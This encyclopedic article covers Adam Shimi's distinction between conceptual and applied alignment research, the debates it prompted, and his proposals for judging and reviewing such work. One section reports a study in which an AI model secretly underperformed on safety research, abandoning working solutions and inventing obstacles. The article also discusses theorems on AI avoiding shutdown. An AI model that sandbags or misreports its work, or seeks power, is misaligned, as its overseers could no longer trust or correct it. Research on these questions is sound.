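# Adam Shimi's distinction between conceptual and applied alignment research

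## What Shimi proposed in 2021 and how readers replied

Alignment research studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Most of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system able to do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as a person. The researchers come from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and software engineering, and they disagree about what the problem is and how to solve it. On 30 August 2021 Adam Shimi, who had come to alignment from theoretical computer science, proposed a way of sorting their work. His post, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), appeared on the Alignment Forum, a public website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work, often without submitting it to a journal.

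Almost every part of Shimi's argument involves the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, on what it called agent foundations. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the focus as mathematical, covering decision theory and reasoners that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. A typical question was how a program should reason about a world that contains the program itself. MIRI called much of this work "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD).

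Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the purpose of such work as "deconfusion" in MIRI's *2018 Update*. To deconfuse a topic is to make it possible to think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old who accepts that 8 + ∞ = ∞ may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. Students today don't have to be as clever as Georg Cantor to avoid this confusion, because they can learn the coherent concepts of infinity that he and later mathematicians worked out.

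People in the field often call it "pre-paradigmatic", a word that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, members of a mature science share a paradigm, a set of assumptions about which problems matter, how to attack them and what counts as a solution. Shimi has contrasted alignment with computational complexity theory, where a trained reader can tell what type of result a paper contains and where it fits without looking at the author's name. Readers of the Alignment Forum mostly had to rely on the author's name to work this out. *A Newcomer's Guide to the Technical AI Safety Field*, which cites Shimi's post, describes a field that clusters around particular researchers and organisations because it has no agreed statement of the problem. A paradigm would not end all argument, since Kuhn thought that scientists choose between frameworks by weighing loose values,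 which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress...* doubted that people who use the word "pre-paradigmatic" share any precise meaning for it, and noted that most of them seem not to have read Kuhn.

### The definitions and the argument

Shimi defined conceptual alignment research as deconfusion and the search for approaches to the problems it reveals. His examples include work on deception (roughly, an AI system behaving well only because that serves some other goal), power-seeking (why systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources) and abstraction (which few facts about a complicated system are enough to predict the parts one cares about). Applied alignment research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing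 fields, such as deep learning and reinforcement learning, to make them more directly relevant to alignment. Shimi expected some work to fall between the two categories, and he did not intend the distinction to separate good research from bad. He called the distinction obvious but thought that committing to it would resolve several disputes.

Those quarrels are mostly about field-building: who gets trained, published, hired and respected. Shimi begins by comparing alignment to a common-payoff game, in which all the players win or lose together. If the field succeeded only at conceptual work, it would understand in the abstract what to do but could not put it into practice in time. Success only at applied work would let researchers build and study models, but without a principled idea of what to beware of or where to steer. Neither kind alone is therefore the "real" alignment research, though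 Shimi admits that he used that phrase for the conceptual side in several conversations and realised hours later that he did not believe it.

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Shimi draws. If the field needs both kinds of research, it cannot drop either, but it can still make sense to call one more important, because a field short of one kind gains more from the next person who does it. Shimi's closing appeal for more help for conceptual research depends on such a comparison.

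Shimi then applies the distinction to publishing. After he argued for a journal in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, Ryan Carey objected that machine-learning conferences were already becoming more open to safety papers. Shimi uses the distinction to explain why this didn't persuade him, since the objection holds only for applied research. As far as he knows, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never publish conceptual work, and the workshops that sometimes take it count for less in peer review, hiring and tenure. He doesn't give a count of submissions or acceptances.

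Shimi also claims that by 2021 applied research had "completely dwarfed" conceptual research in people, publications and prestige. He gives no figures for this either. He argues that this happened because applied work sits within machine learning, is experimental and sometimes formal whereas conceptual work looks like odd philosophy, and uses skills that universities teach and students want, such as programming and data science. Conceptual research depended on the few newcomers who had struggled through the Alignment Forum on their own. MIRI's hiring gives some support to the point about skills, since an organisation with very narrow requirements will grow slowly regardless of the quality of its ideas. MIRI wrote in its 2018 update that it had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual breed of mathematician, and had required new staff to match its research taste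 very closely.

Shimi had grown tired of defending conceptual research in conversation and wanted to know why people resisted it. The last step of his argument is a historical explanation. In 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, MIRI was by his account "pretty much the whole field". Anyone who wanted to work differently had to push against its influence, and Shimi supposes that many applied researchers came to present their work as an alternative to MIRI's. By 2021 the balance had shifted toward applied research, and the old resistance no longer made sense.

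This is conjecture, as Shimi's wording shows ("I'm pretty sure", "I expect"). He quotes no applied researcher who felt that way. He also does not mention a simpler explanation, that people resisted conceptual research because they had looked at it and thought it unlikely to work. In the comments, he gives several reasons of that kind for doubting MIRI's programme.

### Philosophy, mathematics, engineering

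A commenter told Shimi that the split resembled an older MIRI idea, and he added an appendix to explain the difference. The idea comes from *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, which MIRI posted on 4 November 2013. The post uses the study of causation as its model. For centuries philosophers argued over how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without running an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds. MIRI placed every sub-problem of "Friendly AI", the old name for alignment, somewhere in the same progression from philosophy to math to engineering.

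Shimi rejects this as a description of the field in 2021. He writes that by then the vast majority of researchers saw no hope of formalising all of philosophy and implementing the result, though he cites no survey. He also objects that MIRI's sequence leaves applied researchers little to do beyond implementing other people's formal models exactly, when their work contains far more insight than that. Finally, he takes the goal to be deconfusion rather than formalisation, and thinks informal clarification often helps more than formal work. He had written a post about the dangers of formalisation earlier that month, *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*.

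Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, did not recognise the position Shimi was attacking. He replied that the 2013 post only describes research that starts with fuzzy ideas and tries to make them more formal, and that Pearl's work on causality was itself a case of deconfusion. Shimi conceded that he had exaggerated, but said MIRI's older work had left the impression that one must first settle every related philosophical problem in mathematics. Many people, he said, doubted that this much formalisation was possible or that there was time for it. They also thought that AGI might well be "prosaic", built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, in which case the task would be to align neural networks rather than to write down a perfectly aligned system from scratch.

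Bensinger answered that HRAD "has always been about deconfusion", though he agreed that MIRI had done a terrible job of explaining this. He said MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one might align an AGI, immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, and tried to resolve them so that they could return to the sketch. According to him, nobody expected the eventual design to look like decision theory. In his view, confusion about something so basic was a sign that they were badly placed to find a good design, much as people who are unsure whether a machine could in principle compute chess moves are badly placed to design a chess program.

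The documents favour Bensinger's account of what MIRI meant. The 2013 post warns that people are poor at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Its example is Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction that some sophisticated thinkers had taken for a complete solution to the problem of induction. It also presents the mathematical treatment of two toy problems about self-modifying AI as an aid to further insight, not a solution. By 2018, MIRI was stating outright that answers to its research problems would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned AGI. Shimi had the better case about the effect on readers. He and several people he talked to or mentored had come away from MIRI's work believing that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all.

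With the misunderstanding cleared up, one disagreement remains over whether a clear idea should end up as mathematics. In another discussion, a reader had argued that anyone who has completely deconfused a concept should be able to formalise it, so trying to do so is a good test of real understanding. Shimi agreed about complete deconfusion. But alignment researchers already made good use of ideas that nobody had fully formalised, such as deception, and he thought partial clarity was enough for many purposes.

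### Cases on the border

Bensinger then asked where MIRI's newer projects belonged. In 2017 MIRI had begun to write software, much of it in Haskell, to test its researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of numerical weights by which neural networks learn. The work seemed conceptual because it was far from ordinary machine learning, but applied because it involved experiments.

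Shimi replied that the division is between kinds of research, not kinds of researchers. He considered the experiments applied and the rest of the project conceptual. He added that the experiments were a good example of applied research without the usual benefits, since they fell outside the accepted paradigm of modern AI and the big conferences were not open to them.

This answer keeps Shimi's definitions intact but weakens the case he built on them. The benefits he credited to applied research come from belonging to machine learning, so an experimenter who works outside that field does not get them. For advice about where to publish or whom to recruit, how close a researcher is to machine learning may matter more than whether the work is conceptual or applied.

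Bensinger suggested separating the two questions with a grid. One axis runs from prosaic AI to novel AI, and the other from whiteboards to code. Agent foundations is novel AI at a whiteboard, and MIRI's newer software is novel AI in code. The grid also includes careful argument about neural networks by people who run no experiments, which is easy to overlook if "conceptual" is associated only with MIRI. Bensinger placed himself well towards novel AI, though less far than in 2015, and treated whether the field was shorter of whiteboard work or of code as a separate question.

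Shimi thought the grid was valuable but could not replace his distinction. He thought it showed people's bets about how to reach an aligned AGI, whereas he wanted to separate types of research with "very different methods, epistemic standards and needs in terms of field-building". This is the only time in the post or its comments that he claims conceptual and applied research have different epistemic standards. The post itself bases its argument on publishing, recruitment and prestige. Shimi did not explain the standards in the thread, but he developed the idea in later posts.

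Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, suggested a simpler distinction, that conceptual researchers may be those who talk openly about AGI and superintelligence, while applied researchers talk mainly about existing algorithms and hope the results will scale. Shimi agreed that the clusters look like that but held that the difference in methods matters too, and he classified two of Byrnes's posts to show how. He counted *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* as conceptual research, although it discusses existing algorithms at length. He counted *Value loading in the human brain: a worked example* as applied research because it adapts neuroscience and cognitive science to an alignment question.

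The two posts show that Shimi's line differs from Byrnes's, since the one largely about existing algorithms counts as conceptual. They also show how broad the term "applied" is. The post about the brain qualifies only under the half of the definition that covers adapting an existing field, because it is neither machine learning nor, on Shimi's description, an experiment. Clear cases, such as a mathematical essay on agency or an experiment on a language model, are easy to sort, but the classification of borderline cases depends on which half of the definition one applies.

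### Ngo's division by value

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo tried to draw a different distinction, between alignment research and capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. He argues that sorting work by its effects fails because a single result often advances both. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since they disagree about how hard alignment is.

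So Ngo sorts by two features of the research itself. One is whether it aims to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour, however rare. The other is whether the researchers are engineers trying to make something work or scientists trying to understand it. Among the scientists he distinguishes behaviourists, who study what a model does, from cognitivists, who study what goes on inside it. He fills the grid with examples:

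| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (training larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight (supervising work that people could not check unaided) | AI control (safeguards against a model that may be working against its users) |
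| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's internal computations) | Agent foundations |

Ngo calls work near the bottom right corner of his grid alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research, with a spectrum between them. Shimi divides research differently. Agent foundations is his model case of conceptual research, while mechanistic interpretability consists largely of experiments on existing networks, yet both are at the end of the spectrum that Ngo favours. Ngo's grid is also a ranking, which Shimi's distinction was meant to avoid. Ngo thinks machine-learning researchers shy away from studying what happens inside models because the methods are often less transparent and harder to reproduce, and he compares them to the scientists who once looked down on the study of animals in the wild. Shimi had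 likewise seen a field drift towards the work that its institutions found easiest to recognise.

In the comments on Ngo's post, one commenter preferred to define alignment research by its goals, so that work counts if the researcher is mainly trying to work out how to make AI systems aligned. Ngo objected that readers would then have to investigate an author's motives to classify a paper. He gave the example of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, whose papers do not reveal how much he is motivated by concern about alignment and how much by curiosity about neural networks. He added that funders who went by motive would reward people for professing the right beliefs. The commenter replied that people usually state their motives, which makes them easier to judge than the long-term effects of their work, and that the definition was meant for advising researchers, not for awarding grants.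 Shimi had also classified the work and not the person, but only because one project can contain both conceptual and applied work, while Ngo defends the rule as a protection against factions.

The commenter also saw no particular need for people to move from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and thought the move might even do harm. Ngo agreed that such a definition should account for whether a line of research is feasible. This was close to Shimi's worry that MIRI's work might be sound but not be finished in time.

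A later reviewer of the post proposed further axes, including precise versus vague. The reviewer argued that informal research can be a good starting point but must eventually become precise to produce robust solutions, whereas Shimi had refused to make precision a condition of progress.

The phrase "conceptual alignment research" has since gained a narrower sense. *Can we safely automate alignment research* uses it for alignment research that researchers cannot evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. A theorem about idealised agents is conceptual research under Shimi's definition because it clarifies a problem, but not under the narrower one, because a mathematician can check the proof.

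## How to judge research on systems that do not exist yet

In his exchange with Bensinger, Shimi said that conceptual and applied research have different epistemic standards. He explained what he meant in October 2021 in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, which begins with the task of curing a disease that nobody has caught yet. A doctor cannot collect data on such a disease or test drugs on it. Shimi thought alignment researchers were in a similar position because the AI systems that worried them did not exist yet.

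Scientists usually test an idea by building a model, deriving a prediction and checking it against observation. Engineers who don't yet understand a problem often try the best design they can think of, see how it fails and correct it. Alignment researchers can do both with today's models, but they have to argue that what they learn will hold for a much more capable system. They may also get only one attempt, if such a system could do irreparable damage the first time it fails. Shimi says these methods are so dependable in most fields that people can use them without thinking about why they work. He thinks alignment researchers cannot do that, though he does not conclude that experiments are useless.

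He therefore wants researchers to state their "epistemic strategy", how their work is supposed to produce knowledge, so that critics can look for where that strategy might fail. Too often, critics dismiss Alignment Forum posts because they are informal, or experiments solely because they use current technology, without identifying a step where the reasoning goes wrong.

One reader objected that Shimi had left out the main method of modern engineering. Engineers use mathematics and materials science, rather than tinkering, to work out in advance that a bridge will stand. The reader wanted alignment researchers to use formal methods in the same way, writing a program and the proof of its correctness together. Shimi replied that engineers can do this only once the science exists, and that people built bridges without it for thousands of years. He also thought formal methods were far too slow.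 His more fundamental objection, which faster proof-writing would not address, was that a proof needs an exact specification of what the system is supposed to do. He expected that writing one for alignment would be as hard as solving the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

Another reader, who had studied the early universe as a doctoral student, pointed out that cosmologists can't experiment on their subject either. This reader remembered spectacular disagreements about how to apply probability. Everyone relied on intuition, and hardly anyone tried to find out why they disagreed. A field can evidently go on like that for years, which is a good reason to ask people to state their strategies.

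### The power-seeking theorems

Shimi's most detailed example is the claim that most goals would lead a capable AI to seek power. Nick Bostrom called this general idea instrumental convergence. Making paperclips, getting blue pixels on a webcam and making people look happy have almost nothing in common, but an AI with any of these goals would do better if nobody shut it down and if it had more computers. Shimi compares the claim with smoothed analysis, a technique from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need.

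Complexity theorists usually rate an algorithm by its worst case, the input of a given size on which it takes longest. The simplex algorithm solves problems such as finding the most profitable mix of products a factory can make from limited materials. It rates poorly by the worst-case measure because its running time on some inputs grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but it is fast in practice. An average over all inputs would not settle how to rate it, because nobody knows which inputs people will use.

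Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a measure in between, called smoothed analysis. Worst-case analysis looks for the maximum of T(x), the running time on input x. Spielman and Teng add a little random noise to the numbers in x first, and look for the maximum of the average of T(x + noise) over the noise. The simplex algorithm does well on this measure because its bad inputs are like narrow peaks in a flat landscape, and a small push in almost any direction leads off the peak.

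Shimi wanted to interpret the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The theorems use Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is roughly how much reward an optimal agent can collect from there, averaged over many reward functions.

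Turner explains the idea with a toy example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent can take candy or wait, and if it waits, it can then choose chocolate or a hug. It stays forever with whichever of the three it picks. Suppose the agent cares mainly about the distant future, and the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Candy has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and chocolate or the hug has it in the other four, so waiting is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions. Waiting also leads to more power. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among n final states can expect a reward of n/(n + 1), or 1/2 for the agent with the candy and 2/3 for the one that waited.

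The general proof uses the same kind of swapping. Suppose one action gives access to a copy of everything a second action offers, and perhaps more. If a reward function makes the second action better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the first action better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements of any given reward function favour the first action as favour the second. This is what "most" means in the theorems. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on leads to many others. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, avoiding shutdown means staying away from the ghosts.

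The theorems don't imply that every goal rewards power-seeking. Turner gives a counterexample in which a short-sighted agent has about a 91% chance of doing best by going to a state with no further choices. Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but they don't claim that people choose goals at random. They note that some rearrangements are more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also had not worked out when an agent that seeks power would take it from others. That gap matters when arguing from the theorems to catastrophe, the subject of David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

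Shimi's comparison matches the two cases as follows:

| Smoothed analysis of the simplex algorithm | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|
| Possible inputs | Possible goals |
| Add a little noise to an input | Rearrange which states have which rewards |
| Rare inputs that make the algorithm slow | Rare goals that don't reward power-seeking |
| Users want to avoid the rare cases | Designers want to hit the rare cases |

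On this reading, a sceptic can't refute the claim by describing a goal that makes shutdown attractive, because everyone agrees that such goals exist. Shimi lists two objections that would count. Designers may be good at aiming for such goals, or they may choose from a smaller set of goals in which harmless ones are more common. For the second objection, he suggests looking only at small rearrangements of a goal instead of all possible rearrangements.

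That suggestion points to a weakness in the comparison. Spielman and Teng's noise is small, so their result describes what happens close to each input. Turner's rearrangements can move every reward in the world, and the resulting goal may be nothing like the original. The general theorem also doesn't support the image of rare peaks, because it guarantees only that about half or more of the rearrangements favour power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters for a toy world and suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

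In May 2023 Turner raised a more basic objection in a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems treat reward as the agent's goal. In actual training, reward is a signal used to strengthen some of the network's tendencies and weaken others, and the resulting system need not have reward as its goal or behave like an optimal policy for it.

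Shimi had hoped that making a strategy explicit would show how an argument could fail. In this case it revealed objections about the choice of inputs but not the one about the algorithm. That objection is that nobody had shown that training turns a reward function into its optimal policy, whereas complexity theorists know exactly what the simplex algorithm does with an input.

The 2022 paper partly fixes this by replacing optimal agents with "retargetable" ones, whose choices change when someone changes a parameter such as their goal. These include agents that settle for a good enough result and, under certain modelling assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning. Turner thinks these results have a chance of applying to realistic systems. Experiments would have to show whether the assumptions hold.

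### Hardness and barriers

Shimi's second example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once they optimise it hard enough. Someone who puts on running shoes only to run could measure exercise by how often they put them on, but a person trying to maximise that number would put shoes on repeatedly without running. Alignment researchers use the law to argue that it is hard to specify what people want. A critic may reply that people's wishes keep changing, so there is no fixed target for the measure to miss. Shimi answers with a standard argument from computer science, which shows that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version of it is hard. If a fixed target is already hard to hit, a moving one should be too. He admits that people dispute whether the moving target is harder, but his analysis does show that the disagreement is about how the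 two problems compare. A method that could hit any moving target could also hit a fixed one, but a particular moving target might be easy, for example if people came to like whatever the system gave them.

The third example is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's competence and its goals are largely independent. Shimi compares it to the barriers around P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Complexity theorists have proved that three families of techniques cannot settle that question by themselves, so they can quickly discard a proof that uses only those techniques. Similarly, the thesis blocks the argument that a sufficiently competent AI would do what people meant because it would understand what they meant. An AI can understand a wish without caring about it. This objection holds even though some goals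 may require a minimum of competence. A critic has to show that competence alone leads to good goals, or add another premise, perhaps about training. The thesis gives weaker grounds than the barriers for dismissing an idea unread, though, because it is a philosophical argument and they are theorems.

### Clarity, mistakes and hidden assumptions

In other posts from 2021 and 2022, Shimi suggested further ways to judge research. He describes deconfusion as a method that breaks a confusing idea into better understood ones "with an application in mind". The result may be a definition, a new vocabulary or a translation into a clearer field, as with smoothed analysis. Because the application provides a test, he thinks deconfusion is easier to refute than most formal research on fundamentals. But he also counts curiosity as an application, and curiosity provides almost no test.

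He also asks what a piece of work assumes about what future AI systems will be like and what it means for them to behave well. Any proposed solution makes assumptions about both, and two proposals may seem to compete when they only make different assumptions about one of them. Shimi offered this scheme instead of a single paradigm for the whole field, which he feared would lead researchers either to settle on a definition of the problem too early or to spend decades on an abstraction. Readers doubted that anyone was pushing for a single paradigm, and one pointed out that his scheme was itself an attempt at one.

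Shimi does not expect early proposals to work. He looks for "productive mistakes" by people who understand why the problem is hard, meaning failures that teach researchers something about it. A commenter replied that it is difficult to aim for such mistakes. Many ideas that looked like rubbish eventually solved some important problem, but those successes may be poor evidence that such ideas will help alignment researchers, who need to solve one particular problem.

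In June 2022 Shimi, in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, listed six assumptions that researchers in other fields can often make without noticing. Two of them restate his earlier premise: that one can observe the thing one studies, and that one can safely try again after a failure. He credits the Moon landings largely to the second, since parts of the rockets broke constantly and engineers kept fixing and retesting them. The other four are that:

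- the forces involved have known limits, as when cryptographers assume an attacker with limited computing power;
- the system's future behaviour will resemble an average of what it might do now;
- one can study the system in isolation, although hackers have stolen secrets by measuring a chip's power consumption, which the formal model of the chip left out;
- the system responds to interference in a simple way, unlike a cancer that adapts when a drug blocks one of its signalling pathways.

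Shimi insists only that researchers consider all six, not that all six fail in alignment. Conjecture, the company where he worked, expected all six to fail by default. The list is a useful checklist for theory as well as for experiments. For example, Turner's first theorems describe an agent that sees everything in a finite world, which is a strong form of isolation. However, the list gives only reasons for doubt, and a critic could use it to dismiss almost any result.

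### Whose standards?

This leaves open who decides whether a conceptual advance is real. Deconfusion is partly a feeling, and people can feel less confused while their beliefs make no sense. A researcher in agent foundations who made this point also gave an example of successful deconfusion. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians wanted to define a step-by-step method of calculation. Alan Turing's definition, an idealised machine, struck them as right. They then proved that the rival definitions were either equivalent to it or weaker. Those proofs were a better reason to trust the definition than the feeling of clarity, and few ideas in alignment have similar support.

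Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, would judge an approach by a standard from outside the group working on it. Kwa reads Kuhn as saying that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that people with quite different approaches already consider important. Kwa therefore thinks newcomers should find out which problems the various camps recognise and solve some of them, whereas other writers had advised newcomers to spend a great deal of effort explaining their way of looking at alignment.

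This goes against Shimi's proposal, or at least against a careless version of it. If critics may judge work only by the standards of its own strategy, a school with poor standards will keep meeting them. Kwa's rule prevents this, but it can't guarantee that a recognised result will matter. Turner's theorems addressed a 2019 dispute among well-known AI researchers about whether fear of power-seeking machines was mere anthropomorphism. Turner and colleagues published them in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Less than two years later, Turner, the lead author, thought they had little bearing on alignment.

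Researchers also disagree about what experiments can show. The dispute became public in November 2021, in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had described most work in the field as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Shimi replied with what he called a rant, accusing MIRI of contempt for experimental work. He later added that the comment "fails on a lot of points" and apologised. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that other researchers were only pretending to care about alignment. Yudkowsky's claim was that their work, whether or not it was interesting, did little to bring a solution closer.

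A machine-learning researcher in the thread tried to identify the disagreement by predicting that MIRI's staff would find almost any experiment less informative about alignment than he did. Bensinger agreed and gave two likely reasons. MIRI's researchers had more confidence in reasoning from first principles, so they often thought they knew an experiment's result beforehand. They also had less confidence that trends in existing AI would continue up to AGI, so a result they could not predict often seemed irrelevant.

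As a counterexample, the researcher offered the question of whether larger models cope better or worse with situations unlike their training data. Experts had disagreed, he had guessed wrong himself, and the answer taught him something about neural networks. Yudkowsky was unmoved because neither answer would have changed his view. He expected AGI to cope well with new situations almost by definition, and worried that its abilities would carry over to them better than its alignment did. He was more interested in a project at Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, which trained a model to avoid violence, because it might reveal what the model had learned in place of "nonviolence".

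The researcher had shown that the result was surprising, and Yudkowsky was asking whether it was relevant. A result has to be both surprising and relevant to change anyone's mind about alignment. Surprise is easier to check, because people can write down their predictions before the experiment. To establish relevance, as Shimi had said, someone has to argue that what holds for the model in the laboratory also holds for the system that worries them.

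### Experiments in 2026

Shimi's premise is weaker than it was in 2021. Developers now measure misbehaviour in the models they deploy, and some of it closely resembles what alignment researchers used to discuss only in the abstract. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI also gave the model matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as research on making AI more capable.

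This is the kind of direct observation that Shimi thought was unavailable. Because the tasks were matched, their difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and conceded that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The six-point drop could therefore reflect either hostility to oversight or a reasonable ethical objection that the model hid. These call for different remedies, and researchers can't tell which is present from the completion rate alone.

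OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so anyone who tested only that model and assumed its successor would behave similarly would have been wrong. Shimi warned about this kind of mistake when he questioned whether future behaviour resembles present behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but it could study the failure and try again. Shimi also worries about systems whose first serious failure nobody can undo, and an experiment on a model that its developers can still correct does not settle that concern.

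Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show how a good score can mislead. They tested older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on fictional dilemmas in which a model may misbehave. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. This is a measurable example of Goodhart's law. A developer who looked only at the test would have seen progress from both methods. The audits exposed the difference because the training had not targeted them, and they would lose that advantage if developers began to train on similar cases.

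## Journals and peer review for conceptual research

Audits can check a claim about how a model behaves, but a conceptual claim often gets no test beyond a critical reading. In *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (January 2021), Shimi argued that alignment researchers had no reliable way to get such a reading. Reviewers at a big machine-learning conference might give useful comments, but he doubted that they would consider whether a paper helped with alignment. Few posts on the Alignment Forum drew comments as thorough as a peer review. In a statement that Pablo (2022) quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the Alignment Forum's founders had written that they might have invested in a journal or a conference two decades earlier, but that an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. By Shimi's account, researchers put their most careful criticism into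 private Google documents, so other readers never saw it and newcomers without contacts had no way to get any.

Shimi's journal would have an editor from each large alignment organisation and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would have to state why their work was useful for aligning AI systems and separately describe any danger in publishing it. The papers would be free to read, and the journal would publish signed reviews alongside them. Shimi thought anonymity was impossible in such a small field, since by the end of his doctorate he could usually guess which experts had reviewed his papers. He admitted that a named reviewer might be too polite to reject a colleague's bad paper, but people on the forum already criticised each other openly every day.

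### The objections

David Manheim, who works on AI safety and policy, thought the journal would bring no real benefit. Preprints and conferences let researchers build on each other's work quickly, whereas journal papers are often a year or more out of date by the time they appear. A separate journal might also isolate alignment further from mainstream AI and hurt its authors' careers, because narrow journals count for little in academic hiring. If people still wanted one, he suggested an overlay journal, which reviews papers that stay on a preprint server. Shimi liked that idea because it might work without a full-time administrator. On isolation, he replied that computer scientists usually post a preprint, present the work at a conference, and then send a longer version to a journal. Authors could keep the credit for a conference paper and publish the extended version in the new journal,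 though this helps only those whose work a conference would accept.

Ryan Carey objected to a new journal because he thought a journal's main purpose is to certify that work is good, which helps the field and its researchers only if outsiders respect the journal. A new one would start with no more standing than existing minor journals, and another commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers in one of those as probably not worth reading. Meanwhile, the leading conferences were improving. Some had added AI safety keywords, which helped match papers with reviewers who were neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. Carey counted about ten such papers in the past year, and their authors would become reviewers in turn. He conceded that work like "Logical Induction", MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was still very hard to publish, but he found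 that acceptable in exchange for belonging to a prestigious field.

He expected the balance to change in one and a half to three years. When Shimi asked what would have to change, Carey said that he would want most of these conditions to hold:

- AI safety researchers publish three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers in causal inference did in 2021.
- About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who are strongly committed to alignment, and about three more who are mostly committed and have around 10,000 citations each, want to be editors.
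- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into other top AI venues. Carey's guess for 2021 was about 2.
- There is more than a 20% chance that another group will start a similar but worse journal within three years.

A third commenter argued that people worried about catastrophic risk often pick a topic because it matters and mainstream academics neglect it, then move on once it becomes respectable. A journal that tries to confer prestige on their work would therefore always lag behind them, and more papers would not solve this problem.

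Shimi replied to Carey that August that the conferences were opening up only to applied research. This also answers much of Manheim's worry, because a new journal can hardly isolate conceptual work from conferences that already reject it. It does not solve the problem of prestige, because an unknown journal adds no more to a conceptual paper's reputation than to an applied paper's. Carey had already agreed that some good theoretical work had nowhere to be published, but he and Shimi disagreed about whether there was enough of it to justify a journal.

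### Trial reviews on the Alignment Forum

In the same comments, Shimi suggested a scheme that needed fewer resources and put nobody's academic reputation at risk. Anyone who reviewed a forum post according to set guidelines would earn a token to spend on a review of their own work. Newcomers could earn their first tokens by writing a clear summary of existing research. One commenter doubted that this would bring the most useful kind of feedback, such as a suggestion to combine two ideas, because formal reviewers mainly control quality. Another, who had published in physics, said the only useful thing peer review had ever produced was a note about a typo in an equation, but later decided that peer review could be good if done right.

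There is no sign that the forum ever adopted the tokens, but Shimi did try out the reviewing. In February 2021, Shimi asked readers to nominate posts (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*). One researcher nominated several of his own, saying he wanted people to attack only the ideas he was already confident in, since the forum also had to leave room for half-formed ones. Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret then wrote the reviews and collected them as *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*. They hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process.

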